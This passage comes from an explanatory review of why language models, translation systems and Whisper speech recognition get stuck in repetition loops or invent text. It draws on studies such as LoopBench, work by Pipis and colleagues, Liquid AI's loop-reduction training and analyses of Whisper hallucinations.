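where q₀ is the student's probability of restarting and qᵢ is its probability of taking step i. The minimum is at q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. Restarting keeps its full probability because it looks the same in every situation, while the n possible steps have to share the rest.

With p = 0.3 and five indistinguishable steps, the student restarts with probability 0.3 and takes each step with probability 0.7/5 = 0.14. Moving forward is still more than twice as likely as restarting, but each individual step is less likely than a restart, so greedy decoding restarts every time. The same happens with only three indistinguishable steps, where each has a probability of about 0.23.

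The entropy in this example is 2.51 bits, close to the maximum of 2.58 for six options. The model is therefore very uncertain just before it loops, as Ivgi and colleagues' hypothesis requires. It is uncertain about which step to take, which is a broader problem than the missing facts in their list questions.

The next table shows how temperature changes the example. The last column is for a perfect learner, which recognises each situation and gives the correct step a probability of 0.7.

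| Temperature | Student restarts | Student takes the correct step | Perfect learner takes the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 70% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 60% |

A higher temperature gets the student out of the loop, but mostly by making its choices more random. Even at an extremely high temperature, it would take the correct step only one time in six.

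The calculation assumes that the student ignores what it has already written, but a real language model can detect from its earlier output that it has just restarted. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained small models of about 85 million parameters to navigate a network. The start led to a junction with five long paths, only one of which reached the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30%. Under greedy decoding, the trained model went back and forth between the start and the junction, and reached the goal in only 5% of cases, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random. When the paths were shorter and the correct one was easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

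In a variant whose training examples sometimes explored wrong paths, sampling at a temperature of 1 raised the success rate to 72%. The average route length was 67.4, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. At high temperatures, when most of the loops had gone, the student models for maths also wrote longer responses than their teacher.

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The original experiments on networks mishandled padding, the filler tokens that make training examples the same length. Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models and kept their main conclusions. The error did not affect the AIME tests.

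Evidence from real chains of thought is limited to a few examples. In one, the smallest OpenThinker3 model had to find the probability that the last word in an alphabetical list of random letter pairs contained a G, and it kept restating how to form the words. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations from both the model and its teacher at a temperature of 0.7. One of the model's continuations contained a useful new insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's.

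### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop while attempting to move forward. In a second network experiment, the training examples followed randomly chosen paths among the five, starting again after each dead end. A perfect learner would give every path a probability of 20%. The trained model's probabilities were off by only a few percentage points, but the errors tended to be in the same direction each time it returned to the junction. Greedy decoding turned that slight bias into a loop. The model took its most-visited path almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of cases.

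Self-reinforcement alone does not explain this. The model's second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never selected it, so the model had no repetition of it to copy. Pipis and colleagues call these *temporally correlated errors*.

Raising the temperature fixed the problem almost completely here. With random sampling, success rose to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the routes were as short as a perfect learner's. Changing the training examples to slightly favour paths not yet tried also removed the loops, even under greedy decoding. Raising the temperature therefore works well when the learned probabilities are nearly right, but poorly when the model has not learned which step is correct.

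A similar pattern appeared when the smallest OpenThinker3 model tried to count the eight-digit numbers that are divisible by 22 and use each digit from 1 to 8 once. It made an error about the sum of the digits, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error several more times. Pipis and colleagues had the teacher continue from the first contradiction, and it found the mistake in all five attempts. But when they gave it more of the student's text, up to a later loop, it got stuck in that loop all five times. A model that would otherwise have avoided a loop can still fall into one if the text it continues from is repetitive enough.

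Once a loop is well established, sampling may be unable to break it. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that top-p sampling at 0.9 removes every alternative once the repeated token reaches a probability of 90%. With a temperature of 0.7 applied first, this is certain to happen at about 82%. Chen and Wang repeated passages up to 200 times in the input of 11 models. For 71% to 100% of the passages, top-p sampling left no alternative during the last ten repetitions. Sampling without this cut-off always left one, though its probability could be tiny.

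### LoopBench

For *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues built LoopBench, a test made up of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops. There are seven kinds of task, with 100 of each. Three kinds involve long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are logic problems with many steps, such as working out which of 30 people in a circle are lying. The model is instructed to write out every step.

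They distinguish *numerical loops*, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, from *statement loops*, in which whole sentences recur. The table gives the range of rates for each type of model. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6, and the models accessed through an online service used its default settings.

| Models | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| 12 open reasoning models | 9–30% | 4–45% |
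| 3 open base models | 14–21% | 0–2% |
| 5 open instruction-tuned models | 18–25% | 0–3% |
| 6 online models, reasoning on | 4–19% | 0–5% |
| 6 online models, reasoning off | 7–19% | 0–1% |

Numerical loops affected every type of model, while statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. The six online services each offered a version with reasoning and one without. With reasoning, statement loops were more common in all six, but numerical loops were less common in five, and the combined total was lower in four.

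Some of the numerical loops may be correct answers. One sample task is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which could count as a loop. Duan and colleagues set their threshold at 500 because no task was supposed to need more digits. Many divisions also produce repeating decimals, so the numerical loop rates are weak evidence of failure.

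Statement loops are more relevant to the uncertainty hypothesis. Duan and colleagues found that they usually follow an *impasse*, in which the model can't solve the problem but doesn't stop. It writes that an approach has failed, proposes another, and returns to an idea it has already tried. They sorted the sentences in a response into 200 groups according to the model's internal activity, and found that the model began to cycle through the same groups before it repeated any sentence word for word. Ivgi and colleagues saw a similar stage in biographies, where the text degenerated before it repeated exactly.

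Duan and colleagues used this change in internal activity to predict statement loops. A simple classifier gives each sentence a score xᵢ, which is higher when the activity looks more like a loop. The detector then keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in responses that don't loop. A single odd sentence has little effect on the total, but a run of high scores raises it, and the alarm goes off if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

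Across eight models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of loops before they began, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal responses. About half of the test responses contained loops, far more than in ordinary use. If only one response in 20 looped, about six out of seven alarms would be false, even at the lowest of these false alarm rates.

When Duan and colleagues detected a loop, they inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer. Intervening early raised one model's completion rate for chains of thought from 80% to 88%. They did not report whether the answers were right. A model that has reached an impasse but must answer may guess, which would replace the loop with a hallucination.

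### Two findings about size

Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between looping and model size, while Pipis and colleagues found a clear one. Separating the two kinds of loop resolves part of the disagreement. The table shows the LoopBench rates at a temperature of 0.6.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 17% | 45% | 62% |
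| R1-distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 19% | 37% | 56% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 14% | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 22% | 5% | 27% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 26% | 4% | 31% |

The smallest model in each family had the most statement loops, including at temperatures of 0.1 and 1. In Qwen3, numerical loops rose with size and cancelled out the drop in statement loops. Larger models may be worse at long calculations, or they may more often produce a correct answer that happens to repeat. Duan and colleagues' figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

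The decoding method also affects how often models loop. Pipis and colleagues' clearest results come from greedy decoding without a repetition penalty. Duan and colleagues sampled at random and applied a mild penalty, which left few loops to compare on AIME. At a temperature of 0.6, the distilled Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters each looped on two of 30 problems. Under greedy decoding, Pipis and colleagues measured looping rates of 49% and 37% for the same two models on their larger set of problems.

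The choice of models explains more of the gap. Models within one family have fairly similar training, but comparing all models at once mixes the effects of size and training. Two models with 8 billion parameters, both distilled from versions of DeepSeek-R1, had total LoopBench rates of 15% and 41%, and differences that large can easily hide an effect of size.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) supports the trend within families, though it defines a loop differently, as a repeated return to a line of reasoning the model has already rejected. On AIME 2025 with greedy decoding, the distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 83% of its failed attempts, and the one with 7 billion looped in 52%. With top-p sampling, the rates were 48% and 38%. These figures exclude successful attempts, so they are not overall loop rates.

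### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

Most wrong answers from reasoning models don't end in a loop. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) propose that wrong answers develop in two ways. In a *committed failure*, the model settles on a wrong path early. In *persistent uncertainty*, it never settles on a path, and signs of uncertainty build up until the end.

To tell these apart, they trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from measures of token probability such as entropy. They ran it on openings of different lengths, from the first 128 tokens of each chain of thought to the first 2,048, and then on the whole chain. They labelled a model's failures on a test committed if some opening predicted them better than the whole chain did, and persistent if the whole chain predicted them best. Failures were committed in 14 of the 23 combinations of model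 and test, and persistent in the other nine.

Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, but this count overstates the evidence. They labelled a case committed only if an opening stretch did better than the whole text, then counted all 14 committed cases as confirming their prediction that an opening stretch would do better. They also chose the best of several opening lengths, which makes an early peak more likely to appear by chance. The opening stretch's average advantage was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only a few individual cases showed a clear advantage.

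Committed failure resembles hallucination, since the model follows a wrong idea with little further doubt and may reach the same wrong answer each time. Persistent uncertainty resembles the impasse before a statement loop. But Thoria and colleagues did not count loops, and a model can remain uncertain throughout and still finish with a wrong answer instead of looping. Commitment can also produce a loop, as in the eight-digit problem, where the model committed to the same mistake again and again.

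The results also don't show stronger models moving from uncertainty to commitment, which we would expect if the parallel with hallucination held. The Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters showed committed failures on three of four tests, while the one with 122 billion showed them on only one of three.

### Size is not the only kind of strength

Ivgi and colleagues considered models stronger if they had more parameters, longer training or instruction tuning, and found less repetition with each. The results for reasoning models mostly support the finding about size. But more capable models don't always loop less, because training a model to reason can make it both better at maths and more likely to loop.

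Lazaridis and colleagues tested the Gemma 4 models on factual lists with reasoning turned on and off, which keeps each model's knowledge the same. The table shows how many of 64 answers looped in each condition, before any changes to the models.

| Gemma 4 model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 6 | 7 |
| E4B | 6 | 8 |
| 26B | 6 | 4 |
| 31B | 13 | 1 |

The largest model looped least with reasoning off, as Ivgi and colleagues would expect, but most with reasoning on. Five of its 13 loops with reasoning on came from a request for the episodes of *The Wire*, which caused none with reasoning off. There were only eight prompts, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Turning reasoning on cannot have removed any facts from the model, so missing facts may explain what it got stuck on, but not why it looped in one mode and not the other. Perhaps a model without a chain of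 thought writes down a doubtful episode title and moves on, while a reasoning model keeps checking it.

Loops can also account for most failures when the model has the material it needs. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to review stories on 14 criteria. Models trained to write the reviews directly almost always finished. Those trained to reason first failed 4,007 times, and 89% of these failures contained loops. About 96% of the loops occurred on three criteria that required the model to list things. The models could read the story, so a missing fact about the world is an unlikely cause.

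Further training can remove most loops without making a model larger. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026) gives the loop rate of a 1.2-billion-parameter reasoning model at each stage of training.

| After this stage | Loop rate |
|---|---|
| Mid-training (further pretraining) | 15.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 4.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4% |

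Training models to imitate example answers had almost no effect on loops, while training that compared or scored the models' own answers nearly eliminated them. At least for reasoning models, this counts against the idea that instruction tuning reduces loops simply because its examples rarely contain them.

In July 2026, *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from Liquid AI, described a more targeted method. It finds the token that begins the first repetition and trains the model to prefer other tokens at that point. On difficult maths and coding prompts, the loop rate of an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. For Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding, it fell from 22.9% to 1%. Both are small models, so these rates are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

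Test scores also rose, although the training taught the models no new maths or programming. Liquid AI concludes that the loops had kept the models from reaching answers they could already produce. Once the loops were gone, both models scored better at low temperatures than at a temperature of 1. This suggests that high temperatures had helped these models mainly by preventing loops rather than by helping them explore more ideas.

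That is good evidence that many reasoning loops don't require missing knowledge, but it doesn't cover all of them. Lazaridis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with the same method and tested it on 400 prompts. The original model had repeated itself on 181 of them. The trained model repeated itself on none of them, but on 113 of the 181 it still wrote until it reached the output limit.

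## Do translation and speech recognition systems fail in the same two ways?

Translation and speech recognition systems also invent text and get stuck in loops. But they have the source text or audio, so their failures mostly come from processing the input badly rather than from lacking facts about the world. In some experiments the same conditions produce both failures, as Ivgi and colleagues would expect. Stronger systems do not consistently loop less and invent more.

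### Detached and oscillatory translations

Translation researchers count both failures as hallucination. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *detached* translations, which are largely fluent but have little or nothing to do with the source, from *oscillatory* ones, which wrongly repeat words or phrases. These correspond to a language model inventing a manga title and repeating one, respectively.

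In one of their examples, a German headline about tight security at the Tory party conference became "Toughened Laminated Safety Glass - manufacturer, factory". In another, the English source described a fire that started between 10 and 11 pm MDT, a North American time zone. The Lithuanian translation gave the hours and then repeated "Vidurio" ("of the middle") until it ended. The loop began where the abbreviation should have been, so uncertainty about that term may have caused it.

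To detect oscillatory output, the researchers count how often the most frequent four-word sequence occurs in the translation and in the source. They flag a poor translation if its count is higher than the source's by at least two. Suppose a system translates "Der Zug hält in einem kleinen Dorf" (the train stops in a small village) as "The train stops in the village in the village in the village in the village". The sequence "in the village in" occurs three times, and no four-word sequence occurs more than once in the source, so the rule flags the translation. If the translation had one fewer "in the village", the rule would miss the repetition. Comparing the translation with the source keeps the rule from flagging repetition that was already in the source, such as a song's chorus.

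To find detached output, researchers used a method that estimates how much a translation depends on the source and how much on the words already written. They flagged translations that depended unusually little on the source.

### Languages, size and type of model

Guerreiro and colleagues tested three sizes of M2M-100, a family of translation models, on 2,009 Wikipedia sentences in each of 64 directions into or out of English. They also tested SMaLL100, a small model distilled from the largest one. The table gives the average share of translations that were hallucinations of either type. Low-resource languages, such as Welsh and Tamil, have little training text.

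| Model | Parameters | Low-resource | Mid-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M small | 418 million | 15.2% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.034% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.055% | 0.005% |

Average hallucination rates fell as the M2M models grew. In low-resource languages, though, a few translation directions with very high rates dominate the average, and the median rate fell from 2.9% to 1.4%, then rose to 2.2%.

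Detached output was more common in low-resource languages, while oscillatory output dominated elsewhere. Guerreiro and colleagues do not report that larger models moved from oscillatory to detached output. Such a shift would be hard to see outside the low-resource languages because the large model produced so few hallucinations there. Based on the rates, hallucinations fell from about 194 with the small model to about 26 with the large one in mid-resource directions, and from about five to none in high-resource directions.

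The translation model invented more in the languages it had seen least, which are the ones where it is weakest. This is evidence against the claim that weaker models repeat and stronger ones invent. Bad training data may be part of the reason. Over one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text, and some toxic outputs exactly matched translations in the web data from which the training set came, so in those cases the model had learned something false. Ivgi and colleagues looked for this kind of copying from training text and did not find it.

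Size alone does not determine how often a model hallucinates either. SMaLL100 hallucinated less, even though its decoder, the part that writes the translation, has three layers instead of twelve. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that a shallow decoder has to rely more on the source. SMaLL100 was also trained on equal amounts of text for every language pair. Its translations were not necessarily better, however.

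The March 2023 version of ChatGPT almost never got stuck in loops. It more often wrote in the wrong language, added too much text or failed to translate at all. In one case it said there was no way to translate an English sentence into Vietnamese, which is closer to abstention than to hallucination or repetition. The lack of loops fits the earlier results on instruction tuning. But Guerreiro and colleagues could not measure whether ChatGPT invented more, because the method for finding output detached from the source requires access to a model's internal activity.

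### A language model that still loops

In a later study, *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) found many loops in a translator built from a language model. They had the translator, ALMA-7B-R, which is based on Llama 2, translate about half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. ALMA-7B-R hallucinated in 0.127% of translations, compared with 1.743% for NLLB-3.3B, a conventional translation model. Chinese accounts for most of that gap. NLLB-3.3B hallucinated about 14 times as often as ALMA-7B-R across all five languages, but 3.6 times as often across the other four.

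Using the same four-word rule, Tang and colleagues report that 60% to 80% of ALMA's hallucinations were oscillatory. Their figures for single languages range more widely, from 58% for Icelandic to 86% for Chinese. Nearly three quarters of the cases were in Chinese, so the overall share is about 80%.

ALMA is the better translator, yet most of its hallucinations were still loops, which is some evidence against the claim that stronger models mainly invent. But the study does not report what share of NLLB-3.3B's hallucinations were loops, so ALMA may loop less than older systems did. The detector flags translations whose meaning is very far from the source, and would usually miss a fluent translation with one invented name. The 80% therefore describes only the worst failures.

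ALMA could produce a passable translation of nearly every sentence it had failed on, so missing knowledge explains few of these cases. When the researchers sampled 40 alternative translations of each failed sentence and picked the one closest in meaning to the source, 99.6% of the chosen translations no longer counted as hallucinations. Few sentences failed in more than one language, which suggests they were not simply hard to understand. Of 186 sentences that failed in Russian, 17 also failed in Chinese.

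Tang and colleagues then trained ALMA to prefer the good translations to the bad ones, using about 16,600 pairs. This training reduced hallucinations by 96% without changing the model's size, much as Liquid AI's training removed loops from small reasoning models.

### Stuck on a few source words

Some evidence from inside translation models suggests that the two failures are related. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues added typos, capital letters or an extra word to English sentences until a model's Chinese translation went badly wrong. They then estimated how much each source word contributed to each word of the output.

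Normally the contributions shift from one source word to another as the translation proceeds. In both looping and fluent hallucinations, a few source words contributed most, and their contributions hardly changed from step to step. Repeating the same words would explain some of this in the loops, but not in the fluent hallucinations.

The source as a whole contributed slightly more than usual in these hallucinations, so a detector that looks for weak dependence on the source, like the one Guerreiro and colleagues used, might miss some of them. On ordinary sentences, the model's own probabilities were no better than chance at telling hallucinations from other translations, although most of the translations tested were poor in some way. The shared pattern is evidence of a common problem in using the source, but it is not evidence that the model was uncertain in any way its probabilities reveal.

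### Text from silence

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper has an encoder that processes the audio and a decoder that writes the transcript one token at a time, as a language model does. If nobody is speaking, the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that this makes *hallucination* easy to measure, because any text is an error.

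For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in 2023. The speakers included people with aphasia, a disorder that makes it harder to produce language. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained hallucinations, and 38% of these included harmful content such as invented violence. When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a step from a recipe. In other transcripts, Whisper looped. After a sentence about Cinderella arriving at the ball, it added "And she's wearing a pretty dress", then began that sentence again. Koenecke and colleagues call such loops common but do not count them.

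Hallucinations were more frequent for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for other speakers (1.2%). The recordings of speakers with aphasia also contained more time without speech. By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had caused hallucinations still did. Systems from five other companies produced no hallucinations on the 187 recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But those recordings were chosen because Whisper failed on them, so they are a poor test of other systems, and newer systems do invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper, reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25% of files that contained only noise.

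*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, which used 301,317 clips without speech. Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 40.3% of them, and 9.1% of those outputs looped. "Thank you" made up a quarter of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another tenth, probably because Whisper learned from video subtitles. These stock phrases are simple, although Ivgi and colleagues regard invention as a more complex fallback than repetition. Cutting the same sound to a different length often changed the phrase, so the sound alone did not determine it.

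### When speech and noise mix

Loops were much more common when a recording also contained speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly, added silence or other sounds before or after the speech, and looked for loops and for stock phrases from a list. With added silence, 68% of the detected failures contained a stock phrase and 34% a loop (a transcript can contain both). With other sounds, the figures were 22% and 80%. The method misses any invention that is not on the list, so the true share of loops was probably lower.

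One possible reason is that speech gives the decoder some text to copy, whereas pure noise does not. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the recordings with added silence also contained speech.

The best evidence for a shared cause is that loops and stock phrases both almost disappeared when the added sound was removed. A program that kept only the stretches with speech reduced the share of files with detected failures from about 21% to 0.2%. Whisper could already transcribe the speech, so the audio without speech must have caused nearly all the failures of both kinds.

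With wider beam search, loops fell from 78% to 54% of detected failures. This change can be misread as inventions replacing loops, so the table converts the published shares into percentages of all files.

| Beam size | Files with a loop | Files with a stock phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | 17% | 13% |
| 5 | 15% | 15% |

Loops stayed about as common as before. Their share fell only because stock phrases tripled.

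### Larger recognisers and quieter ones

Tests of Whisper give some support to the claim about model strength. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whisper small wrote text for 73% of clips without speech and large-v3 for 87%. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) compares large-v3 with turbo, a version whose decoder has 4 layers instead of 32. Large-v3 wrote words for 90% of clips of non-speech sounds and turbo for 81%, but the two were nearly equal on silence and music.

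Turbo looped far more than large-v3. In recordings that repeated a word or phrase a known number of times, turbo's transcripts had 18 times too many repeats at the 95th percentile, while large-v3's had exactly the right number. Large-v3, which has the stronger decoder, looped less and invented at least as much, as Ivgi and colleagues would predict. But these are only two models, and they may differ in training as well as size.

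The internal activity of Whisper's encoder also seems to indicate when a clip is likely to cause a hallucination. Aparin and colleagues used this activity to detect such clips, and by changing it they cut large-v3's hallucination rate from 87% to 27%. Language models have a similar internal signal for unfamiliar names.

Training a speech recogniser to write nothing when there is no speech can go wrong in the same way as training a chatbot to abstain. A Malay version of turbo, whose training included audio without speech, wrote words for only 9% of non-speech clips. But it recovered just 41% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 68% for turbo, so it had learned to write less in general rather than to recognise silence. Both Malay models that Zolkepli tested also had worse runaway repetition than turbo, so training can reduce hallucination while making repetition worse.

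Zolkepli got better results by training large-v3 on silent clips together with clips in which a voice actually said phrases like "thank you for watching". The best version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips, down from 62%, and recovered 83% of spoken phrases, up from 70%. Kang and colleagues' control experiment with "I don't know" labels was consistent with this result.

### An unclear input is not a missing fact

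The Tanemura prompt asks for titles that do not appear in the text. A translation system has the whole source sentence, but it may not know a word in the other language or be able to follow the source to the end. When the audio is silent, a speech recognition system has nothing to transcribe and only has to stop. Zolkepli's results show that training can teach a system to do this, so the uncertainty is epistemic in a broad sense, but training cannot recover a word that noise has completely drowned out.

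The parallel supports the idea that systems writing one token at a time can invent text or loop when their input gives them too little guidance. This idea is broader than the one Ivgi and colleagues tested, and the parallel cannot show that missing facts make chatbots loop. These studies also did not track whether a single output moves from correct text to invention and then to repetition.

Speech recognition would be a good way to test for that order, because researchers can control how much information the system receives. They could add noise to a recording in small steps and note the levels at which each size of Whisper starts to invent text and starts to loop. Zolkepli's benchmark already contains 1,200 recordings of speech mixed with noise at five levels.
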